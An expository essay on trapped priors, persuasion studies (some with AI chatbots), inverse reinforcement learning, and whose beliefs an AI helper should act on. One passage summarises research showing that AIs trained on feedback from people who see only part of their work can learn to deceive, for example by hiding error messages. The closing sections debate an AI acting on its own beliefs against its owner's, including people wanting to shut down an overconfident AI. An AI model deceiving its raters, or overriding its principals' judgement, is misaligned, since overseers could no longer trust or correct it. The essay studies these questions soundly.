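The first two groups updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires after informative clues, though some participants gave the clues too much or too little weight. After a reset, participants who read the story responded to the next informative clue roughly as if they had started again from 50%.

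These people were doing the opposite of clinging to a belief, but the result can look similar. In a simulation based on the experiment, readers of the story needed a median of 74 clues to become 95% sure of either suspect, compared with 42 when the empty clues were replaced with plain messages. An assistant that knew only that someone was still undecided after 60 clues might suspect her of resisting the evidence.

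In these experiments, the people who come closest to holding a fixed belief are those Qiao calls non-movers, who keep reporting the prior whatever ball they see. Qiao estimated that 14.4% of 193 students at Purdue University were non-movers, 68.3% were Bayesian, and the rest relied on the best fit. The shares depend on how the analysis treats mistakes. When Qiao allowed the groups to differ in how noisy their answers were, the best-fit group grew to about a third.

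The figure for non-movers is also uncertain because the Bayesian answer in several problems was close to the prior, which makes a Bayesian hard to tell from someone who ignored the ball. Qiao classed 28 students as non-movers, 18 of them with a probability above 90%. Each task offered only one ball as evidence, and a student who ignores one ball might well respond to twenty, so 14.4% is not an estimate of how many people have trapped priors.

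### Political arguments and conspiracy theories

Experiments with urns may be a poor guide to beliefs that people care about. For political beliefs, Alexander cites an experiment that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. They gave 48 students, half of them supporters of capital punishment and half opponents, two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other finding that they do not. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better done, and afterward reported holding its original view more strongly. Alexander calls this pattern a sure sign of a trapped prior.

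Disagreeing about the quality of the studies is not necessarily a fault, since a Bayesian can also lose trust in a source, as the listener did with the park's warden. The growing confidence on both sides is more worrying. But Lord and colleagues asked the students how their views had changed instead of comparing their views before and after. Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993) used both measures. Students again reported that their views had become more extreme, but their before-and-after ratings showed little such change.

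Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three much larger survey experiments, on capital punishment, gun control and the minimum wage, and published them as *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* Participants on both sides tended to move in the direction of the information they received. Their views remained far apart, but two people who both respond to evidence can still disagree for a long time, especially if they started far apart.

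Political scientists have also looked for a "backfire effect", in which a correction strengthens the belief it was supposed to correct. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported one in 2010 among conservatives who read that investigators had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, choosing issues where they thought backfire was likely. They reported in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) that no correction produced it. If trapped priors usually led people to treat contrary evidence as support for their beliefs, backfire should have been easier to find.

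Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because believers can count any official denial as part of the plot. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate how likely it was to be true. An AI model then argued against the theory in conversation, using the person's own reasons. Afterward, participants rated the theory again. In the second of two experiments, with 903 participants, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale among those who discussed their theory with the AI, and by 1.4 points among those who talked to it about something unrelated.

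In the first experiment, with 1,290 participants, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why it worked. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. Telling participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presenting the exchange as a debate, or halving the length of the AI's messages made no clear difference. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. This suggests that participants were responding to the evidence, and that friendliness or the novelty of talking to a machine was not enough.

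Belief fell at every starting level, including among strong believers. In the conversations that used evidence, it fell by an average of 8 points even among people who called the theory very important to how they saw the world. People who had heard many counterarguments before responded about as much as others. Those who remembered the earlier counterarguments as weak responded less, though it is hard to know whether they had judged those arguments fairly.

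These results don't show that participants changed their beliefs as much as they should have. Someone who goes from 80.5% to 65.9% has treated what was said in the conversation as about twice as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. That seems modest for a well-informed rebuttal of a false theory, but a listener who suspects that a skilled speaker could make a good case for anything would be right to discount the rebuttal. Most participants still thought the theory more likely true than false. In the second experiment, 23% of those who began above the midpoint ended below it.

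Participants gave their second rating immediately after the conversation, so the experiments do not measure how long the change lasts. Costello and colleagues' original 2024 study found that belief fell by about 20% on average, with no sign of the effect fading after two months. Political persuasion seems to fade faster. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about half the effect of talking to a persuasive chatbot remained after a month in Britain, and about a third in the United States. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations that argued against people's views reduced their confidence for up to 21 days, while conversations that argued in favour did not raise it.

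How evidence is presented may matter as much as its quality. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and their opinions moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 21 points.

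These people's opinions more likely stayed stable over the eight weeks because the subject did not come up often, or because they paid little attention when it did, than because they were immovable. This fits Alexander's suggestion that trapped priors are trapped only relative to the evidence an ordinary life provides. However, the experiment measured opinions about a policy, so the 21 points may include changes in what people valued as well as in what they believed.

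### Fear and exposure therapy

The idea of a trapped prior began with phobias, and clinicians have tested treatments for phobias for decades. *Better Safe Than Sorry*, by Omer Van den Bergh and colleagues, reviews earlier findings rather than testing a treatment. It proposes the mechanism that Alexander took up, in which expectations crowd out raw experience. The mechanism explains how fear might survive harmless experience, but the paper does not establish how often this happens.

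Alexander supports the idea with a claim about flooding, a treatment that exposes patients to what they fear at full strength from the start. On this account, a patient could spend all day in a room with a friendly Rottweiler and come out more afraid, which is why therapists now begin with pictures and work up slowly.

Isaac Marks and colleagues (1971) gave 16 phobic patients both flooding and a gradual treatment, in different orders, and flooding reduced their fear more. The trial was small, and much of the flooding took place in the patients' imaginations, so it is not strong evidence that flooding is better. But this result is hard to reconcile with the view that immediate exposure to something frightening generally makes fear worse.

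Later research on fast treatment suggests the same thing. In 1989, the psychologist Lars-Göran Öst reported on 20 patients with specific phobias who each had a single session, lasting about two hours on average. Four years after treatment, 90% were much improved or fully recovered. The therapist moved in steps and with the patient's agreement, so this was not flooding, but the patients still faced what they feared within an afternoon instead of over months.

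*Psychological Approaches in the Treatment of Specific Phobias* (Wolitzky-Taylor et al., 2008) combined 33 randomised trials. Exposure-based treatments did much better than no treatment and also beat placebos and other therapies. Multi-session courses did only slightly better than single sessions, and only on some questionnaires. Alexander gives a different reason for gradual treatment, but it may still be the sensible choice because patients who find flooding unbearable will refuse it or leave.

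A fear of dogs can last for 20 years and then shrink in an afternoon. The simplest explanation is that the patient avoided dogs all that time, so she never encountered evidence against her fear. A therapist brings a dog into the room and makes sure that the patient stays and looks at it. Success shows that the fear could change in most of these cases. It does not show that the patient followed Bayes' rule, because therapists also reassure patients and teach them to handle the animal.

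Fear sometimes comes back after treatment. Jayson Mystkowski and colleagues (2002) treated people who were afraid of spiders and later tested them in either the same place or a new one. More fear returned in the new place. If the woman in the park learned in a clinic that dogs are safe, she may have learned this only about dogs in clinics, so her assistant should not assume that the lesson will carry over to her walk.

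### How common is lasting resistance?

Contrary evidence probably seldom strengthens a belief. Wood and Porter looked for this effect on 52 issues and found none, and the clearest older example relied on people's own descriptions of how they had changed. Beliefs that do not move at all are harder to count, because an average fall of 14.6 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a minority moved a lot. The participants in Qiao's study whose beliefs did not move, and the 10% of Öst's patients who did not improve much, suggest that some people do hold such beliefs. But Qiao's participants saw a single ball at a time and Öst's patients had a single session, so neither result shows that more evidence would have failed.

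Much of what looks like resistance is probably slow movement, which can look like permanent resistance when the effect of evidence fades. Suppose a man is 80% sure of something false, and a conversation once a month lowers his belief by 10 points. If half of the accumulated effect wears off before the next conversation, he will be 10 points below where he started after the first, 15 after the second and 17.5 after the third, and he will never get below 60%. He responds to every conversation but always thinks the claim is more likely true than false, so someone who met him once a year could easily think his prior was trapped.

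To tell him from a person who really is stuck, a researcher would have to give strong evidence repeatedly, check that he noticed it, and record his beliefs before and after each occasion for months. Most of the experiments on politics and conspiracy theories gave participants only one conversation. Velez and colleagues ran theirs for eight weeks, but they presented arguments only occasionally and deliberately made them easy to overlook. So the evidence counts against the idea that trapped priors are widespread, but leaves open whether a small number of people have a few beliefs that no realistic amount of evidence would change.

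### When beliefs and behaviour disagree

Most of these studies measured what people said, and people who say they have changed their minds do not always act differently. According to Vanguard, about one in ten people in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote after talking to a chatbot, but the psychologist David Rand, a senior author of the studies, warned that voting intentions are not votes. Corrections can also change people's beliefs without changing their attitudes. Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood found in 2019 that fact-checks made Donald Trump's supporters more accurate about his claims but did not change how they felt about him. This is consistent with Bayes' rule if the supporters did not value him for his accuracy.

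Experiments with real money give mixed results. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with an AI or another person, and neither kind of advice changed what they did. The results are compatible, because a fundraiser tries to get a donation and an adviser may not. But they show that a designer can assume little about a person's behaviour just because a conversation took place.

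People with phobias may act either more or less afraid than their stated beliefs suggest. Therapists often measure fear by how close a patient will go to an animal as well as by how afraid she says she is. The psychologists Stanley Rachman and Ray Hodgson pointed out in 1974 that what patients say, what they do and how their bodies react can change at different speeds. A woman who has just finished treatment may walk past a dog while still telling her assistant that it will probably bite her. Another may say that dogs are safe but still take a detour around them out of habit. An assistant that only asked questions would classify only the second woman as recovered, while one that only tracked their walks would classify only the first as recovered.

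## Estimating beliefs, values and updating faults from behaviour

An assistant that walks to work with someone every day will observe far more of her choices than her stated opinions. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers an agent's values from its behaviour. The designer first writes down a model of how beliefs and values produce actions. An algorithm then searches for the beliefs and values that would make the observed actions likely under that model.

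### Running a model of choice backwards

Nobody picks the best option every time, so these models usually include some noise. In a common version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

e^(α × expected utility of the option)

If α is zero, the person chooses at random. The larger α is, the more reliably she takes the better option.

Suppose the assistant watches the woman take the detour on three mornings, before she has met any dogs. It sets α at 0.5 and initially considers three descriptions of her equally likely. Bayes' rule then applies to these descriptions just as it did to her hypotheses about dogs.

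| Description | Expected utility of crossing | Chance of one detour | Chance of three detours | Probability of the description afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure that dogs are dangerous | −8.01 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 63% |
| 10% sure that dogs are dangerous | 7.91 | 27.8% | 2.1% | 1% |
| 10% sure, with a dread of dogs that costs her 5 | 2.91 | 82.4% | 56.0% | 35% |

Three detours make it very unlikely that the woman is calm and free of dread, but they barely help us tell whether her belief or her dread explains them. If dread lowered her utility by 15.9 instead of 5, crossing would be worth −8.01 to her under both descriptions, and we couldn't tell them apart however many detours we observed.

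Economists separately developed much the same method, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economics and machine learning arrived at the same formula for noisy choice but explain the noise differently. Economists assume the person responds to things the observer cannot see, while machine learning researchers often assume she deliberately randomizes her actions. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

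A specification of someone's preferences has to predict their choices and also give the right reasons for them. A route planner can work well if its predictions are accurate, even if its model of why people choose their routes is wrong.

### False beliefs and temptation

A model that treats every departure from the best choice as random noise will wrongly estimate the values of people who keep making the same mistake. For example, someone who smokes every day but wishes she could quit will seem to value smoking. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman tried to fix this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016) by inferring a person's values, false beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together.

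The model describes an agent by its utilities, its prior, its noise level α, how steeply it discounts the future, and whether it foresees its own changes of mind. An outcome d steps away counts for 1 ÷ (1 + kd) of its full value, where a larger k means steeper discounting. If k is 1 and each step is a day, the agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, it changes its mind and takes the $100. Sophisticated agents foresee this change, unlike naive agents.

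Evans and colleagues tried the method on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two doughnut shops. In one episode, the agent sets off along the shortest path to the café but goes into a doughnut shop it passes. The algorithm inferred that the agent was either very noisy or naive. If it was naive, it must have valued the café more than doughnuts, because it set off for the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts when it passed them.

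In another episode, the agent takes a longer route and reaches the café. A sophisticated agent might do this to avoid the doughnuts. But the longer route also passes the noodle shop, which is closed, so the agent may have wanted noodles without knowing that. We therefore have to infer the agent's belief about the shop and its preference for noodles together. If it thought the shop was open, it probably likes noodles, but if it knew the shop was closed, the route is no evidence about noodles either way.

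The agent was invented, so it had no true preferences to check these answers against, and Evans and colleagues compared them with human judgements instead. They told 120 people that the agent knew which shops were open, and showed them earlier episodes in which it had gone to the café. These people rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Another 71 people, who did not know what the agent knew, wrote explanations in their own words. For each of the two episodes, their three most common types of explanation were also the algorithm's three highest-scoring ones. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation.

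In the last comparison, 50 people saw the agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once, and 54% of them thought it preferred the café. The algorithm assigned that conclusion a probability of 59%. A model that didn't account for temptation would have inferred a preference for doughnuts.

The match is less impressive than it looks. The 54% has a margin of error of seven points, so people may have been evenly split. The figures also measure different things, since one is the share of people who reached a conclusion and the other is one algorithm's confidence in it. More generally, people's agreement with an algorithm shows that its reasoning is natural, but both could be making the same mistakes.

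The model's most important limit for the woman in the park is that its agents can start with false beliefs but always update by Bayes' rule. If she has a trapped prior, the algorithm cannot find it, because no description on its list includes one. It would have to attribute her detours to an extreme prior, a dislike of the park or a lot of noise.

### Why behaviour does not split uniquely

Adding faulty updating to the list, along with every other bias psychologists have found, cannot solve the problem without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which corresponds to the utility function, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. For any behaviour and any reward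 function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

The one-line proof is that the planner can ignore the reward function and output the behaviour. The woman's walks are an example of how much this leaves undetermined.

| Crossing unharmed | Crossing with a bite | Detour | How she chooses | What an assistant would do for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −90 | 6 | takes the option with the highest expected utility | keep her from being bitten |
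| −10 | 90 | −6 | takes the option with the lowest expected utility | look for a dog that bites |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | follows a fixed rule, whatever she wants | nothing in particular |

All three rows predict the same walk after every possible history of dogs. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Two minus signs are enough to turn the first row of the table into the second, so simplicity hardly helps us tell whether a woman hates being bitten or longs for it.

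The third row does even better, because its length is close to the minimum. Any program that contains the right planner and reward function can produce her behaviour with one more short instruction, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The third row needs only that shortest program and an instruction to ignore her values. A realistic account also has to record how far each of her choices falls short of what she wants, which probably makes it longer. This last claim is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human irrationality. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true account is very short.

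Their appendix gives an example in which both beliefs and desires are uncertain. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that loses only if he has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and believe, given the odds, that he doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his manner that he does have them. Calling fits both of these opposite goals because each is paired with a different belief. For most people, watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would settle which goal she has, and the same idea will help with the dogs.

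Nobody thinks that the woman wants to be bitten, because people assume that others are usually fairly good at getting what they want. They did not learn this assumption from her walks. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, and argue that people must share many of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Assuming that the woman is roughly sensible rules out the last two rows of the table, but it does not distinguish between a strong prior, dread and faulty updating, because a roughly sensible person could have any of them.

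### Learning the biases from data

A neural network might be able to learn a person's biases even if nobody can list them all. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tested this idea on simulated people who walked around grids in which a few squares carried rewards or penalties. Some walkers were optimal. Others gave in to temptation, planned only a few steps ahead, or were over- or underconfident about where a step would take them. Each type also had a noisy version.

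To work around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues assumed that a walker plans in the same way on similar grids, and added one of two other assumptions. In one method, they first trained the network to model the walker's planner on 7,000 grids where the walker's rewards were known. In the other, they started without any known rewards, initialised the network as an optimal planner, and adjusted it to fit the walker's behaviour. They scored each method by the share of the available reward that an ideal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

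| Method | Average score over all types of walker |
|---|---|
| Network that assumes the walker is optimal | 67% |
| Network that assumes the walker is noisy but unbiased | 80% |
| Network that learns the planner from grids with known rewards | 90% |
| Network that starts from an optimal planner and adjusts it | 86% |
| Network that learns planner and rewards together from scratch | 3% |

Learning the biases was therefore better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network planned less accurately than an exact planning algorithm, which scored 98% when the walker really was optimal, against about 87% for the learning methods. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the gain from learning. That seems too pessimistic in general, because the exact algorithm scored below 10% for some of the noisy walkers and averaged only 72%.

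The method that scored 3% correctly predicted 72% of an optimal walker's steps on new grids, more than any other method. The exact algorithm recovered the rewards almost perfectly but predicted only 26% of the steps, partly because several steps are often equally good. Choosing the method that best predicted behaviour would therefore have meant choosing one that learned almost nothing about what the walker wanted.

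### How much damage a wrong assumption does

Every model of a person is somewhat wrong, so a designer needs to know whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that this depends on which part of the model is wrong. With unlimited data, the noisy-choice formula gives the right ranking of policies even if the observer has the wrong noise level. But if the observer is even slightly wrong about how the agent discounts the future or what it expects its actions to lead to, the inferred reward function can be badly wrong. On a scale where 0 means two reward functions agree and 1 is the greatest possible distance, no error in these assumptions is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5, where the two functions are close to unrelated.

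A tiny error about someone's beliefs can cause a large error about her values. Suppose she thinks an event has a 1% chance, and is offered a bet that pays £99,000 if it happens and loses £1,000 if it does not. The bet is worth nothing to her on average, so she is indifferent. An observer who thinks she puts the chance at 1.1% will value the bet at £100, and will have to explain her indifference by supposing that she dislikes gambling enough to give up £100 to avoid it. If the stakes are a hundred times larger, so is the imaginary dislike. These are worst cases, and most people's values may not be so finely balanced, but the theorems show that a designer cannot rely on a nearly correct model without checking.

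Larger errors do damage in ordinary cases. Suppose the assistant has read the park's bite records and assumes that the woman believes them too. When it sees her take the detour, it infers that an unharmed crossing is worth less than 6.1 to her, when it is worth 10. It will then keep her out of the park even on a day with no dogs.

Even the right model may not be enough to infer the values of people who give in to temptation. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Joining has a utility of −1, exercising then has a utility of −16, and the benefit afterwards has a utility of 30. Under the discounting that Evans and colleagues used, with k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 +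 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of people who discount this way does not generally reveal enough about their values to work out what would be best for them.

### When choices do reveal beliefs

Rawat and Rust explain the difficulty using a problem with two states and two actions. Behaviour provides two numbers, but by their count a full description of the agent has eleven. The missing numbers have to come from assumptions or experiments.

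Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true frequencies. The observer can then measure the frequencies and solve for people's values. Some newer algorithms never estimate anyone's beliefs and learn directly from records of what followed each action, but Rawat and Rust point out that they rely on the same assumption without stating it. If a woman may have a trapped prior, this assumption rules out that possibility from the start.

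The opposite approach is to assume the values and solve for the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis that Rust co-wrote. It is reasonable to assume that a server cares only about winning the game, so if she often serves wide at a certain score, she presumably thinks that doing so improves her chance of winning it. The researchers restricted the form these beliefs could take, estimated them, and concluded that distorted beliefs explained why the players' serves were suboptimal.

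This works in tennis because players are trying to win points, which the score records. If a server avoided wide serves because of a sore shoulder, it would look as if she thought they lost points. The woman's walk to work has no comparable measure of what she wants, so an observer who didn't know she dreaded dogs could mistake the effect of that dread for the effect of a belief.

Experiments can supply some of the missing information. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that watching an agent in two sufficiently different environments reveals its rewards up to a constant. Suppose the woman likes the park and the detour equally when the detour is worth 10 and bites are impossible, and again when the detour is worth 6 and the chance of a bite is 4%. In the first case, an unharmed crossing must be worth 10. In the second, 0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × (bite) = 6, so a crossing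 with a bite must be worth −90.

But this estimate assumes that she herself believes the chance is 4%. If she thinks it is 8%, the same choices mean that a bite is worth only −40 to her. Varying the environment lets an observer distinguish her values from one another, but it distinguishes them from her beliefs only if the observer knows what she believes about each environment.

A designer may not need to identify all of a person's beliefs, values and updating faults. Rawat and Rust note that even when several descriptions fit people's past behaviour equally well, observers can predict how people would respond to some changes, because the descriptions all imply the same response. For other changes, the descriptions imply different responses, and a wrong description will predict the wrong response even if it fits past behaviour perfectly.

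### Feedback from people with mistaken beliefs

Many AI systems learn from people's judgements of the system's behaviour instead of from people's own actions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of an AI's behaviour, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that explains their judgements. A mistaken belief can distort these judgements just as it can distort people's actions.

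In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Leon Lang and colleagues studied people who see only part of what an AI does. If a learning algorithm assumes that these people see everything, it rewards behaviour that looks good to them. An AI installing software might learn to hide error messages, or to impress people at the expense of the job. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, training produces at least one of these faults. If the algorithm knows exactly what people saw and how they formed beliefs from it, it can in some cases recover their values up to a constant, but in other realistic cases several sets of values remain possible.

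In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy consider people who judge clips that stop before the outcome. Suppose the woman watches a clip of someone walking up to the park gate and rates it badly because she expects a dog to bite the walker inside. An algorithm that assumes she is judging only what the clip shows will conclude that she dislikes gates. They recommend a model in which people add up what they have seen and their estimate of what will follow. They prove that an algorithm using this model can recover people's goals even when those estimates are wrong. The result still assumes that people judge the clips in roughly this way.

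### Trying the method on language models

Language models are convenient subjects for these methods because researchers can put them in the same situation repeatedly, with no memory of earlier trials. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three models play games about sharing money and looking after a common resource. They instructed the models to adopt 24 sets of priorities, such as caring only about their own earnings or mainly about the environment.

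From the choices, they estimated how much weight each model gave to its own earnings, the other player's earnings, inequality and the environment. They also estimated how reliably each model picked the better option, how much it discounted later rounds, how often it looked only one step ahead, whether it tended to repeat its choices, and how often it chose at random. Estimating all of these together matters because a small contribution to the common fund could come from selfishness or short-sightedness.

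The joint method predicted new choices better than versions that assumed perfect planning, and a description fitted to one game helped somewhat to predict choices in the others. Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of choice tasks meant to measure preferences, ten established and five new. The preferences measured this way did not consistently predict the models' choices in the games. A designer who relied on a questionnaire alone could therefore be wrong about how the same subject would act, although people may be more consistent than language models.

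The study tests whether values can be separated from faulty decisions, but it leaves out beliefs almost entirely. Abels and colleagues told each model what rule the other player would follow, and assumed that it believed them. They also had far more data than an assistant could hope to get. Each model played about 1,400 episodes of each game under each set of instructions, including 100 situations that it faced ten times each. An assistant can watch the woman walk to work only once a day, and because she remembers earlier days, she never faces exactly the same situation twice.

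### A procedure for the woman and the dogs

After seeing the person encounter 200 quiet dogs and take 200 detours, the assistant has three leading explanations: a very strong prior, a dread of dogs, and faulty updating. More walks of the same kind will not quickly distinguish between them, but the assistant can arrange three kinds of choice that will.

The assistant should start by offering the woman small bets on whether a dog will bite. A volunteer in thick padding will walk past the next dog in the park. The woman chooses between winning £10 if the dog bites the volunteer and winning £10 if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls. The assistant varies the number of red balls until she switches from one bet to the other. By Savage's method, switching at 18 means she thinks a bite is about 18% likely. Both bets pay the same prize, so the estimate does not depend on whether she likes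 gambling or how much she values money.

Like the tennis study, this test relies on a known goal, since she surely prefers £10 to nothing. It assumes that her utility for money does not depend on whether a dog bites the volunteer, which is why the volunteer wears padding. It also assumes that she thinks dogs are as likely to bite the volunteer as to bite her.

The assistant next looks at choices in which dogs are certainly harmless. On some mornings every dog in the park wears a muzzle, and on others the park is empty. For each kind of morning, the assistant measures how many extra minutes of detour she will accept before she crosses the park instead. If she fears only bites, she will accept the same detour on both. If she dreads dogs themselves, she will accept a longer detour when muzzled dogs are there, and the difference measures her dread. Because the assistant compares the two kinds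 of morning, it does not need to know how much she likes the park. The comparison does require that she believe muzzles work, which the assistant can check with another bet. If she avoids even the empty park, the explanation is probably habit or something else about the place.

New evidence should come last, because it may change the beliefs that the other tests measure. Ten inspectors separately examine the park's dogs, and each is right 80% of the time. If the dogs are safe, about eight will say so and two will disagree. The two dissenting reports cancel two of the others, leaving six, each of which should divide her odds that dogs are dangerous by four. Together, these six should divide the odds by 4,096. The assistant then repeats the bets.

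| Explanation of the detours | Red balls at which she switches | Muzzled dogs compared with an empty park | Red balls after the inspectors' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior from eight earlier bites, now 54% sure of danger | 11 | no difference | fewer than 1 |
| Dread that costs her 5 | fewer than 1 | longer detour to avoid the dogs | fewer than 1 |
| 90% sure of danger, no updating | 18 | no difference | 18 |
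| 90% sure, updating at 8% of the proper rate | 18 | no difference | 16 |
| 90% sure, but sees the 200 quiet dogs as no evidence about the park | 18 | no difference | fewer than 1 |

The last row shows why to use evidence of known strength. A woman who thinks the 200 dogs were quiet only because they were on leads looks exactly like one who never updates, until she hears something she accepts as evidence about the park.

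This test assumes that she trusts the inspectors as much as their record deserves. To check, the assistant can have equally reliable inspectors report on something she has no feelings about, such as whether the pond is clean. If she ignores those reports too, she may distrust inspectors or be slow to learn about everything. If she listens to them about the pond but not about the dogs, the case for a trapped prior is much stronger.

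The assistant should not rely on single answers, because repeated answers in Qiao's experiment differed by 9 points on average. That is more than the gap between 11 and 18 red balls, so the assistant would have to repeat the bets on different days to tell those two apart. The fall from 18 to almost none is much easier to detect, but it requires ten inspectors, because a single favourable report would lower the number of red balls only from 18 to 14.

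She also receives the inspectors' reports in words, so they test how she uses evidence but not how she perceives dogs. If she mistakes a friendly pounce for an attack, she may accept every report and still come home from the park more afraid. The assistant can check for this by asking her what each dog did and comparing her answers with a recording.

Her results may also fit none of the rows. She may bet as if bites almost never happen and cross a park with muzzled dogs as readily as an empty one, yet still take the detour whenever the dogs are unmuzzled. Unless she dislikes something else about unmuzzled dogs, this would fit the idea that one part of her mind decides her bets and another decides her route.

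## Choosing whose beliefs the AI acts on

Suppose the tests show that the woman updates by Bayes' rule and avoids the park only because she has seen less evidence than her assistant. She is new to the town, has met none of its dogs and is 90% sure that they are dangerous. The assistant started at 50% and has read reports of other people's crossings, which it has no time to show her before this morning's walk. It wants to choose the route with the higher expected utility for her, and could use any of three sets of probabilities:

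- the AI's beliefs: its own prior, updated on the reports
- her current beliefs
- her updated beliefs: her prior, updated on the reports she has not seen

The detour is worth 6 to her. The table gives the expected utility of crossing.

| Harmless crossings in the reports | By the AI's beliefs | By her current beliefs | By her updated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 (detour) | −8.01 (detour) | −8.01 (detour) |
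| 10 | 7.95 (cross) | −8.01 (detour) | 0.07 (detour) |
| 20 | 9.67 (cross) | −8.01 (detour) | 8.00 (cross) |

If the assistant had time to show her the reports, her current beliefs would then match her updated beliefs. With 20 reports, that would end the disagreement. But more reports would not help if she thought the dogs in them were quiet only because they were on leads.

### Demski's case for using her beliefs

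In *Policy Alignment*, Abram Demski argues that a helper should do what the person would want it to do, judged by her own beliefs. Demski first called this "policy approval". *Approval directed agents* describes a different idea, a machine that estimates how highly a person would rate each of its actions. Demski's helper scores an action as

sum, over all states, of (her probability of the state, if the AI takes this action whenever it has its present information × her utility for the state)

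She is therefore judging a rule for the AI, and that rule can depend on information she does not have. She can want the assistant to choose the park whenever it has read 17 reports of harmless crossings, even if she has read none. As with the plans she made on the first morning, the best rule by her prior is nearly always to update that prior on whatever the AI learns. Demski's proposal therefore usually leads to the same choice as her updated beliefs, even when her current beliefs favor a different one.

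If there is no time to find out who is right, an AI that acts on its own beliefs may carry out a plan that people expect to do a lot of harm. Demski concedes that such an AI might have prevented this situation, since people value having a say in big decisions and their utilities should reflect that.

The argument holds even if the AI's prior happened to match the real world perfectly, because people who could not check the prior might reasonably think the AI overconfident and want to shut it down. If the AI could explain, in terms they understood, why its prior must be right, they would want it to use that prior.

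An AI of Demski's kind still needs beliefs of its own, because it has to estimate what the person thinks. Demski considers this less dangerous. The AI drops any plan it knows she would strongly object to, so it goes wrong only by misjudging her probabilities or utilities.

There is also a mathematical reason to keep her probabilities and utilities together. Demski's formula gives the same answer after a Jeffrey-Bolker transformation, so the AI does not have to find out which of the equivalent probability-utility pairs is the true one. An AI that combines a person's utilities with its own probabilities does, because its answer can depend on the pair. The neighbour's choice of route fits both an even prior with ordinary utilities and an 80% prior with rescaled utilities. Suppose his assistant is 30% sure that dogs are dangerous. With the ordinary utilities, crossing is worth 3.93 and the detour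 6, so the assistant keeps him out of the park. With the rescaled utilities, crossing is worth 15.45 and the detour 11.63, so it sends him in. The conflict disappears if the assistant is certain which state he is in, because rescaling does not change the order of outcomes within a state.

### The lottery ticket

Rohin Shah argues that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket whatever its owner believes. He agrees that explaining first would be better, but supposes that the AI can't, perhaps because it found the numbers by running a very complex simulation of the world.

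Demski replies that the right act depends on what the owner thinks of the AI. If she thinks it is usually right when it is this confident about a lottery ticket, she will want it to buy the ticket each time. She has no reason to want that if she thinks its confidence about tickets is unreliable.

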